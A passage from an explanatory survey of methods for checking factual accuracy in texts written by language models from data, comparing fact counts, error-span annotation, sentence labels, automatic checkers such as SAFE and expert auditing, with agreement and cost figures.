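|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a clear sky | Blue | "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" | hallucination | no hallucination | 0 |
| Capital of France | Paris | "Paris, founded in 1887" | hallucination | hallucination | 0 |
| Capital of France | Paris | "Lyon" | hallucination | hallucination | 1 |

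The false founding date is a hallucination under both definitions, but it is not a contradicted fact because the reference contains no date. Precision calculated from the two counts would therefore be perfect for this answer.

Three small language models answered 300 questions each, and a human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. The annotator checked the reference first and searched for outside evidence if the reference wasn't enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and gave the same label to 271 of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.81, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.88. Agreement was lowest, at 0.69, for questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

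Valjakka and colleagues then had seven language models label the same 900 answers once per definition, with a separate prompt for each. The table gives the results for four of these models. The human annotator found hallucinations in 45 percent of the answers. The kappas measure agreement with that annotator, averaged over the three models that wrote the answers.

| Model that labelled the answers | Hallucinations, faithfulness prompt | Hallucinations, correctness prompt | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, correctness prompt |
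|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 48% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71% | 44% | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 44% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57% | 19% | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Changing only the definition of a hallucination nearly doubled the rate that GPT-5.4 reported. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers as hallucinations under the faithfulness prompt, while the human annotator labelled 153. Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed much less between the two prompts, so it apparently accepted many true additions even though the faithfulness prompt told it not to use outside knowledge. Llama-3-8B missed most of the hallucinations under the correctness prompt.

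Two further tests support the explanation that true additions caused the difference. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the additional material from answers, the share of correct answers that the faithfulness prompt mislabelled fell from 53 to 23 percent. They also tried a more detailed faithfulness prompt and a shorter correctness prompt with GPT-5-mini, and found that the definition affected the results but the level of detail didn't.

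The human labels followed the other definition, so even a perfect application of the faithfulness prompt would have disagreed with them. The low kappas under that prompt therefore don't mean that GPT-5.4 misapplied it. For texts written from tables, the size of the effect would depend on how much the writer adds beyond the table. It could be very large for human-written basketball reports, which contain much that isn't in the box score.

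### The case for leaving unsupported facts out

Annotators can identify a contradiction from the table alone, so two annotators following the same rules should reach the same verdict, regardless of when they check or what they know about basketball. To find out whether an unsupported fact is true, they have to consult other sources.

In *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation*, Reiter and Thomson (2020) report that an experienced annotator can need 30 minutes to check a 300-word basketball text. Counting only supported and contradicted facts would take newcomers about 14 minutes for a report of average length, at the pace González-Corbelle and colleagues measured. Even with research, annotators cannot always verify a claim. In *Generation Challenges*, they could not verify a player's scoring average "on the season so far", because the available sources give averages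 for whole seasons but not up to a particular date.

Annotators could instead judge whether the writer was allowed to add the fact, but the answer depends on the purpose of the text. A newspaper may want its reports to mention a winning streak, while a hospital may want patient summaries to contain only what is in the record.

These are good reasons not to count unsupported facts as contradicted, but they don't justify leaving those facts unrecorded. An annotator who follows the 2021 instructions already has to recognise an unsupported fact to ignore it, so recording it would take only a moment more. Outside research is needed only to check whether the fact is true, and researchers could do that for a sample. *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) shows that a separate count is practical, since its annotators separately counted errors about the input,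 information absent from the input, and omissions.

Unsupported facts don't seem to be especially hard to agree on, either. In the study by Song and colleagues, annotators agreed about as well on the number of unsupported facts in a text as on the number of contradicted ones. A third count, for unsupported facts, would have shown the five invented facts in report C.

### True facts in a misleading order

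A report can also mislead without inventing anything. Suppose the play-by-play records show that the Bulls cut a 20-point lead to eight before Lee left the court. A report reads: "Lee left the court with five minutes to go. The Bulls cut a 20-point lead to eight." The records support both sentences, but together they suggest that the Bulls caught up because Lee was gone.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test made from texts of this kind. In its main example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing with John first, so Mike's violence looks like a reaction to it.

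The test uses 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts. For each one, gpt-4o-mini first listed the events in order. A program then shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new text by adding one event at a time as the next thing that happened. Zheng and colleagues controlled the difficulty by varying the share of event pairs in the wrong order. With ten events, 36 to 40 of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order at the easiest level and 3 to 6 at the hardest. They also had the model retell the correct summaries in other ways, such as with flashbacks, so that a checking method can't succeed just by rejecting any unusual order of telling.

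Annotators inspected 200 of the misleading texts. At every level of difficulty, at least 96 percent differed in meaning from the original summary, and at least 98 percent left the individual events unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues then tested how well automatic methods could tell the correct texts from the misleading ones. The score below is the probability that a method rates a random correct text above a random misleading one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

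| Method | What it checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | individual facts | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | individual sentences | 56.6% |
| gpt-4o-mini | the whole text | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | individual facts and the order of events | 65.3% |

FactScore splits a text into small facts and has a language model check each one against the source. It did no better than guessing, which is almost inevitable because both versions contain the same facts. The language model was again gpt-4o-mini, so the drop from 64.2 to 50.5 percent comes from the method, not a weaker model.

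The low score for whole texts is more surprising, because gpt-4o-mini had all the information it needed and still often missed the wrong order. DoveScore, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, did only slightly better, even though it explicitly checks the order of events. Current models would probably score higher. The study didn't test human annotators, who may notice a reversed story more easily, at least if they read the whole text. The workers in the 2021 study saw only four randomly chosen sentences, so they had little chance of noticing that a story was reversed.

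Zheng and colleagues describe the misleading texts as consisting entirely of true statements, which is correct only if the order of events doesn't count as a statement. A story that places the violence after the outing makes a false claim about their order. Annotators could therefore catch some of these texts by checking the order given by words like "then" and "after". This would work for baseball, where the data include each play. A basketball box score contains totals but not the sequence of plays, so most claims about order would be neither supported nor contradicted, and the two counts would still miss them.

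### Important omissions

A report could give ten correct statistics about Lee and never mention who won. It would have ten supported facts and no contradicted ones, the same as a report that covers the result. Leaving out difficult facts can even improve the counts, because the system then makes fewer mistakes.

In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025), people rated omissions and additions separately. The systems in this competition wrote short texts from two to seven database entries, and at least two people rated each text from 1 to 7 on several criteria. These included "No-Omissions", whether the text contained all the information in the table, and "No-Additions", whether it contained only information from the table.

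The table shows the average ratings for four of the seven systems. The ratings are for English texts on the kind of data for which most of the seven systems had training examples.

| System | Main component | No-Additions | No-Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | GPT-4 and a smaller model | 5.62 (1st) | 5.33 (5th) |
| SaarLST | Mixtral-8x7B and rules | 5.50 (2nd) | 5.75 (1st) |
| RDFpyrealb | rules only | 5.47 (4th) | 5.72 (2nd) |
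| DCU-NLG-Small | rules and a small model | 4.50 (7th) | 4.59 (7th) |

DCU-ADAPT-modPB, the only system that used GPT-4, ranked first at avoiding additions but fifth at avoiding omissions. Its lead over SaarLST and RDFpyrealb for additions wasn't significant, but its deficit for omissions was. Four language models rated the same texts and ranked it first for additions and sixth for omissions. Someone who checked only what the texts contained would have picked it as the most accurate system and missed what it left out.

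Sedoc and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 between the human rankings for omissions and additions. This is limited evidence that one rating can replace the other, because it covers only the six systems that took part in every task and so leaves out DCU-ADAPT-modPB, the system with the clearest difference. Sedoc and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may also have had trouble telling the two criteria apart. In English, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64 for omissions and 0.67 for additions, after a selection process excluded workers who agreed too little with the others.

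The GEM definition of an omission doesn't work for sports, because a report that included every record in a box score would be unreadable. Evaluators have to decide which facts matter, for instance by using the human-written report as a guide. *Tree-of-Text* had far fewer contradicted facts than Chain-of-Thought, but its basketball reports contained 56 percent of the records that the journalists had used, compared with 63 percent for Chain-of-Thought. A journalist's choice of facts isn't the only good one, so some of the missing records may not matter.

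### Errors of unequal weight

Every contradicted fact has the same weight, so the worse of two reports can have better counts. If one report gives three substitutes an extra rebound each and another gets only the winner wrong, the first has three contradicted facts and the second has one. Most readers would still prefer the first.

Weighting errors by seriousness could correct this. If a wrong rebound total counts as 1 and a wrong winner as more than 3, the second report scores worse. But the result then depends on the weights, and annotators would have to agree on both whether something is an error and how serious it is. The yes-or-no labels used by Valjakka and colleagues have a similar problem because they treat an answer with one wrong detail the same as one that is entirely wrong.

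The right weights also depend on what the text is for. Ji and colleagues point out that there is very little tolerance for hallucination in descriptions of patient data. An average of 0.44 contradicted facts per text might be acceptable if they are all rebound totals, but not if some are drug doses. Researchers can avoid choosing weights by listing the contradicted facts they found, or at least by separately counting those that would change a reader's main conclusion, such as a wrong winner or diagnosis.

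## What do other ways of checking find?

Annotators can mark the wrong words in a text instead of counting its supported and contradicted facts. Unlike the two counts, this records which facts were wrong, so other people can check the errors, sort them by seriousness or use them to test a program. Thomson and Reiter designed their 2020 protocol for basketball reports this way and meant it as a gold standard for judging cheaper methods.

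### How the error-marking protocol works

Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, as the fact-counting studies did, but selected them much more strictly. They had the most success with workers who held the platform's "Masters" status and a US bachelor's degree. To qualify, candidates had to find at least 70 percent of the errors in a report that the researchers had already checked. Of the 18 people who took this test, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and one passed but took no further work. The other three, all men who regularly played or watched basketball, annotated all 21 reports in the main experiment.

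Each annotator received the reports as Word documents and looked up the claims on statistics websites. They highlighted the exact words that were wrong and gave each error one of six types. The table shows how many errors of each type the reports contained.

| Type | What it covers | Errors in 21 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Wrong figures, in digits or in words | 184 |
| Name | Wrong people, teams, places or days of the week | 105 |
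| Word | Any other wrong word, such as "out-scored" for a team that scored less | 80 |
| Context | Phrases that are literally true but misleading where they stand | 19 |
| Not checkable | Claims that would take too long to check, or that nobody could check, such as what a player was worried about | 6 |
| Other | Anything else, such as nonsense | 3 |
| No majority | Errors on whose type the annotators could not agree | 21 |

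Suppose that the Hawks in the running example had won their previous game but lost the one before it. An annotator would then mark two errors:

> Lee scored 24 points on 9-of-15 shooting as the Hawks won **112**-102, their **third** win in a row.

Both are number errors, and the corrections are "110" and "second". If the Hawks had won three in a row, the annotator would mark only "112". For a claim about a much longer streak, the annotator would probably choose "not checkable", because the instructions limited how many earlier games to look up. A recent loss would still disprove the claim, since a team that lost last week can't be on a ten-game winning streak.

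The researchers then merged the three sets of marks and kept the errors that at least two annotators had found. This took some judgment because annotators could mark the same problem differently. One might highlight "Boston Celtics" and another "the Boston Celtics", or one might mark a wrong name where another marked the two numbers after it. In such cases, the researchers recorded one problem, in its simplest form. They also tried five annotators, but it made little difference to the results.

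Each annotator earned $8 per report, so three annotators cost $28.80 per report, including Amazon's 20 percent fee. The researchers also spent about half an hour on each report. The annotators agreed well on the type of error, with a Fleiss' kappa (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.79.

The 21 reports contained 418 errors, or about 7 per 100 words. The protocol doesn't count supported facts, so it can't measure factual precision. A report with five errors in twenty claims has the same error rate per 100 words as one with five errors in sixty claims, if the two are the same length.

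### How many errors do the annotators miss?

*Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) examined a larger set of 90 reports, whose merged list contained 1,836 errors. All three annotators had marked exactly the same words and chosen the same error type for 1,040 of these. Four people reviewed the other 796 and unanimously confirmed 88 percent of them. Three of the four were the original annotators, so the check wasn't fully independent, but it suggests that nearly everything on the list is a real error.

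It is harder to establish whether the list is complete. Thomson and colleagues report that each annotator found 82 to 87 percent of the errors on it, and any two together found at least 96 percent. These figures are weaker evidence of completeness than they seem, because an error generally got onto the list only if two of the three annotators had found it. Even careless annotators would therefore average about two thirds, and any pair would almost always include someone who had found a given error on the list. An error that fewer than two annotators noticed doesn't lower the scores.

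A second experiment gives better evidence. Researchers inserted 355 errors into 40 reports written by journalists. They swapped players' names, changed numbers by up to about 30 percent, and replaced words such as "win" with their opposites. Three annotators checked each report, and 94 percent of the inserted errors were found by at least two of them. If annotators miss errors independently, one annotator finds about 85 percent. The inserted errors were simple, so the rate for errors such as misleading comparisons is probably lower. None of the fact-counting studies of sports reports included a test like this, although it would have shown directly how many contradicted facts the raters missed.

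The annotators also found 63 errors that the journalists had made, an average of 1.58 per report. For example, one journalist wrote that a player was on court for 43 minutes when the correct figure was 34. With about 14 sentences per report, that is 0.11 errors per sentence. In the 2021 study, crowd workers had counted 0.07 contradicted facts per sentence in journalists' reports, and in the two repeats they counted 0.66 and 1.53. The annotators checked different games and judged truth instead of agreement with the table, but these differences are too small to explain why the counts in the repeats were six to fourteen times as high as theirs. The original count was about right for the journalists, and most of the contradicted facts in the repeats must have been workers' mistakes or unsupported facts.

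The journalists' reports also had 3.25 uncheckable statements each, compared with about one in the neural systems' reports. Journalists know things about the teams that aren't in any table. A system that only avoided errors would do better than a journalist by this measure but would leave out much of what makes a report worth reading.

### Errors in summaries by language models

Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) adapted the protocol in *Input Matters* to test two language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The models summarised 30 NBA games from play-by-play data, a log of more than 450 shots, fouls and other events per game. This is harder than writing from a box score, because the model has to add up the events itself to give a player's total.

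Each model received every game in three formats. The first was the original unstructured log, in which a single phrase may contain the player, the type of shot and the distance. For the second, the researchers separated these details into table columns. The third was JSON, which labels each piece of information and nests related pieces together. From 30 games in three formats, the two models wrote 180 summaries, in which the researchers found 3,312 errors.

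| Input format | Llama, errors per 100 words | Qwen, errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured log | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table with separate columns | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 2.17 | 2.14 |

JSON reduced the error rate by 69 percent for Llama and 65 percent for Qwen compared with the unstructured log. Structure may not explain the whole reduction, because the original log shortens names to "L. James" while the other two versions have "LeBron James", and some of the errors with unstructured input were wrong first names or players from other teams. The comparison between JSON and the table is fairer because the researchers built both from the same fields. JSON lowered the error rate relative to the table by 32 percent for Llama and 27 percent for Qwen.

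Over all formats, Qwen made fewer errors than Llama per 100 words (3.82 against 4.29) but more per summary, because its summaries were longer, averaging 505 words to Llama's 408. Qwen made 19.3 errors per summary and Llama 17.5, so an editor correcting the summaries would have slightly less to fix in Llama's.

The researchers divided word errors into objective ones, such as calling a jump shot a layup, and subjective ones, such as calling an ordinary play a "pivotal moment". Subjective errors make up about an eighth of all the errors and are twice as frequent per 100 words in Qwen's summaries as in Llama's. The researchers also marked any statement that goes beyond the game's data as not checkable, including "third straight victory". Their annotators would therefore mark the streak in the sentence about Lee whether or not it was true, which brings this version of the protocol closer to checking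 against a source table.

One of the researchers annotated all 180 summaries, and a second annotator independently checked nine of them. In those nine, the two found 188 different errors, and both marked 151 of them, or 80 percent. Agreement was 96 percent for number errors, 57 percent for objective word errors and 31 percent for subjective ones. Number errors made up 60 percent of the errors in the nine summaries, compared with 33 percent in the full set. With the full set's mix of errors, the same rates would give an overall agreement of about 70 percent.

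Relying on one main annotator is a weakness, especially since that person was an author of the paper, whose hypothesis was that structured input would help. The paper doesn't mention hiding the input format from the annotator. Bias could perhaps explain a small difference, but it is unlikely to explain why one format had three times as many errors as another. A single annotator was probably used because each summary took 30 to 60 minutes, and one qualified volunteer withdrew over the time required.

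Even with JSON input, the error rates imply roughly 9 to 11 errors per summary. The annotators in *Tree-of-Text* found only 0.44 to 2.11 contradicted facts per basketball report by gpt-4o-mini, a model of about the same age. Box scores are easier to write from, and *Tree-of-Text* had no category for opinions, which could explain some of the gap. But the gap is large enough to make it more likely that its annotators overlooked errors.

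### One label per sentence

Annotators can also work faster by giving each sentence a single label. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, used this method to build TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers by language models to questions about documents. Annotators chose between four labels:

- "Supported", if the document backs the sentence.
- "Contradicted", if the document conflicts with it.
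- "Not Mentioned", if the document neither confirms nor refutes it.
- "Supplementary", if the sentence makes no claim relevant to the question, such as a remark that the answer relies on the article.

The first three labels match the classes of supported, contradicted and unsupported facts, but they apply to whole sentences. When several labels seemed equally relevant, annotators had to prefer "Contradicted" to the others, and "Not Mentioned" to "Supported". The sentence about Lee would be "Contradicted" because of the 112, and the label would not reflect its correct details or its winning streak. The whole answer then receives the strictest label given to any of its sentences. In one example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg has the right dates and place, but counts as unfaithful because it adds a figure of over 50,000 casualties that isn't in the document.

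Coarse labels avoid disputes over what counts as one fact, but the task was still hard. After two rounds of training, the 18 annotators were right about 77 percent of the time individually, and 89 percent of the time when two of them agreed. If their mistakes had been independent, two annotators who agreed would have been right at least 92 percent of the time, so they probably shared some mistakes. Fleiss' kappa for answers with three votes was 0.46. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the length of the documents, which average about 9,300 characters and reach 94,000. A box score is more compact, so annotators may do better with one.

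To compensate, the researchers collected more votes. Two annotators first labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and another two did so if there was still no clear majority. This focuses the extra effort on disputed sentences, where it is needed, but it can't correct a mistake that the first two annotators both made.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the answers were faithful, and it judged 74.9 percent of them correctly. Calling every answer faithful would have been correct for 65 percent of them. The figure for a trained person is 77 percent, but it seems to refer to single sentences rather than whole answers, so it can't be compared directly with the model's.

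### Programs that look for errors

In 2021, Thomson and Reiter organised a competition to find quicker ways of producing the same list of errors. *Generation Challenges* reports the results. Four teams received 60 annotated basketball reports to develop their methods, then had to find the 622 errors in 30 new reports.

| Method | Errors found | Marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Laval University, program and one person | 84% | 88% |
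| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, program | 69% | 76% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature, program | 52% | 49% |
| Laval University, program alone | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom, program | 8% | 31% |

The best fully automatic method used fixed rules to write many true sentences from the game data. For each sentence in the report, it picked the true sentences closest in meaning and gave them to a language model trained to mark the words in the report that didn't fit. It found about three quarters of the wrong names and numbers (roughly twice the share that relation generation finds), half of the wrong words, and none of the context errors. Because it checked one sentence at a time, it could not detect that a player appeared among the wrong team's scorers.

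The Laval team's program highlighted possible errors, and a person then decided which were real. Two thirds of the program's highlights were wrong, and it missed half of the errors. The person's final list contained far more of the errors and far fewer false alarms, so the person evidently didn't just accept the program's suggestions. The person also found three quarters of the context errors, while no program had found any.

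One person working with the program found 84 percent of the errors, about the same as each of the three annotators working without it. So the program seems to have saved time rather than helped the person find more errors. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Laval team, because the three annotators' own marks determined which errors were on the list.

Of the 622 errors, 84 were not found by any program. Only 27 of these were simple, such as one player's statistics under another player's name. Another 26 involved comparisons between teams, as in a report that had the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28", and 14 came from sentences about "the only other" player to reach some total. To check such a sentence, a program has to find every player who reached the total and check that the report has already mentioned all the others. *Generation Challenges* warns that such errors will make up a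 larger share as systems stop making simple ones.

### SAFE and the crowd workers

Language models soon let researchers check texts without building a program for each subject. In 2024, Wei and colleagues, who also introduced F1@K, presented SAFE, which checks long answers against the web. A language model splits an answer into facts, rewrites each to make sense by itself, searches Google for evidence, and decides whether the results support the fact.

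Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with labels that crowd workers had given to 16,011 facts from biographies in an earlier study. The verdicts and labels agreed on 72 percent of the facts. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves. They sided with SAFE in 76 cases and with the crowd workers in 19, and found both wrong in the other five. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the crowd workers.

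If the 100 cases are typical and every label that SAFE and the crowd workers agreed on is correct, SAFE was right about 93 percent of the time and the crowd workers about 77 percent. Both assumptions tend to raise these figures, because a program and a person can make the same mistake. The standard also favoured SAFE, because SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web, while the crowd workers had checked facts against Wikipedia. A crowd worker who correctly followed the instructions would therefore be marked wrong on a true fact that is missing from Wikipedia.

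The result is a good reason not to treat crowd labels as the truth. It is weaker evidence that a program can replace careful annotators like Thomson and Reiter's, because SAFE was never compared with them. SAFE also checks facts against the web, so to measure agreement with a source table, someone would have to replace its search step with a table lookup.

### Language models as span annotators

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can mark error spans in texts written from data. Four language models wrote the texts, which were weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The error types included "contradictory" and "not checkable", which correspond to contradicted and unsupported facts. They also included misleading, incoherent and repetitive passages.

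The researchers gave 230 crowd workers a qualification test and had the 50 who passed annotate 1,200 texts. Six language models from late 2024 and early 2025 annotated the same texts with the same guidelines. The best three, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, mostly agreed with the crowd workers as closely as the crowd workers agreed with one another.

Even o3-mini's marks overlapped little with the crowd workers', scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.46 if the type of error didn't have to match. To find out who was wrong, the researchers judged a sample of marks without knowing where each came from.

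| Verdict | 108 marks by language models | 108 marks by crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 49 |
| Partially correct | 14 | 4 |
| Real error, wrong type | 13 | 17 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 |

About half of the marks were fully correct in both groups. By model, correct marks ranged from 5 out of 18 for GPT-4o to 12 out of 18 for Gemini. Each model's sample had the same number of marks for each error type, so vague types such as "incoherent" counted as much as contradictions. The share of correct marks would probably be higher if the sample had matched the actual mix of error types. The check covered only what annotators had marked, so it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

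Some of the models' incorrect marks were too strict, such as marking a rounded temperature as misleading. Others came from misreading the data, as when a model wrote that it contained no wind speeds although it did. Kasner and colleagues conclude that language models can't simply replace human annotators, but are a reasonable choice where the alternative is crowd workers. Annotating 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini and about $500 with crowd workers.

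The models in this study are well out of date. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement with the human annotator in Valjakka and colleagues' study suggests that newer models are better checkers. But strong models can still give different totals, as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Song and colleagues' study. Anyone who wants to know how many errors a text contains still needs a sample that people have checked carefully.

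### Experts as auditors

A program can also produce an argument for a person to judge. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DeepFact* with research reports, which are long surveys of the scientific literature that language models write after searching the web. They had PhD-level specialists check claims from reports in their own fields.

A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made four in five of these by putting an error into a real sentence from the reports, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The others were narrow claims that their cited sources clearly supported. Working alone, the experts were right on 60.8 percent of the test claims. An expert who rejected every test claim would have scored about 80 percent, if any kind of rejection counted as correct, so the experts must have accepted many false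 claims.

In the next stage, a language model checked the same claims. Where its verdict differed from the expert's, the model had to supply evidence, and the expert compared this with the existing reasons and kept the stronger case. After four rounds with increasingly capable models, accuracy on the test claims had risen to 90.9 percent. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as one-time labellers.

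The experts and the models reached the 90.9 percent together. The experts had more time, a second look at disputed claims, and evidence they hadn't found themselves, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the change of role. The procedure also flags only claims where the model and the current label disagree. If an expert and every model accept the same false claim, nobody looks at it again. The hidden test claims are therefore essential to the method, because they show how often this happens.

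Checking a claim in a research report can take hours, while finding a player's rebounds in a box score takes seconds, so we can't infer much about annotators of sports reports from the experts' 60.8 percent. But the division of labour would transfer easily to sports reports. A program could show the cell that contradicts each suspicious number, and a person could confirm or reject the contradiction without searching the table. We could use some altered reports, like the ones Thomson and colleagues made, to measure how many errors the program and the person both miss.

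*DeepFact* also shows how quickly automatic checkers become outdated. Its own checker, which reads whole documents instead of search snippets, was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on the research claims. These claims were much harder than the biographical facts on which SAFE had done well.

### Comparing the methods

The table sets these methods beside fact counting, represented by the 2023 repeat in which González-Corbelle and colleagues reported both agreement and pay.

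| Method | Unit | Errors it covers | Agreement or accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact counts by crowd workers (González-Corbelle and colleagues) | Facts in sampled sentences | Contradicted facts | Alpha of 0.22 for contradicted facts | £0.73 per worker for four sentences |
| Error marking by three screened annotators (Thomson and Reiter) | Error spans | Untrue, misleading and uncheckable statements | Kappa of 0.79 for the type of error | About $30 per report |
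| Error marking by one researcher (Sundararajan and colleagues) | Error spans | The same, plus opinions | Both annotators marked 80% of errors in a sample | 30 to 60 minutes per summary |
| Sentence labels (Chen and colleagues) | Sentences | Contradicted and unsupported statements | Kappa of 0.46; one annotator right 77% of the time | Two to six annotators per sentence |
| Program and one person (*Generation Challenges*) | Error spans | Untrue, misleading and uncheckable statements | Found 84% of errors; 88% of marks correct | Much less time than three annotators |
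| SAFE (Wei and colleagues) | Facts | Facts that a web search doesn't support | Agreed with crowd workers on 72% | $0.19 per answer |
| o3-mini (Kasner and colleagues) | Error spans | Contradicted, unsupported and misleading statements, and poor style | 10 of 18 marks fully correct | $0.0036 per text |
| Experts auditing models (Huang and colleagues) | Sentences | Contradicted and inconclusive claims | 61% accurate alone, 91% after four audits | Expert time, up to hours per claim |

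Readers can't use the fourth column to rank the methods, because an alpha, a share of errors found and a share of correct marks measure different things on different texts. The most useful figures come from errors whose location the researchers already knew, and only a few of the studies report such figures.

The sensible way to check a report written from a box score depends on how the result will be used. A developer comparing fifty versions of a system can use a current language model to mark the errors, after testing it on a few dozen reports that people have annotated. A newspaper deciding whether a system is fit to publish needs to check at least a sample as carefully as Thomson and Reiter did, because it is looking for rare errors. They suggest a target of 0.1 errors per sports story. At that rate, annotators would have to check about 100 reports to find ten errors, at a cost of around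 $3,000, and a method that raised even one false alarm per report would produce about 100 false alarms alongside those ten errors.
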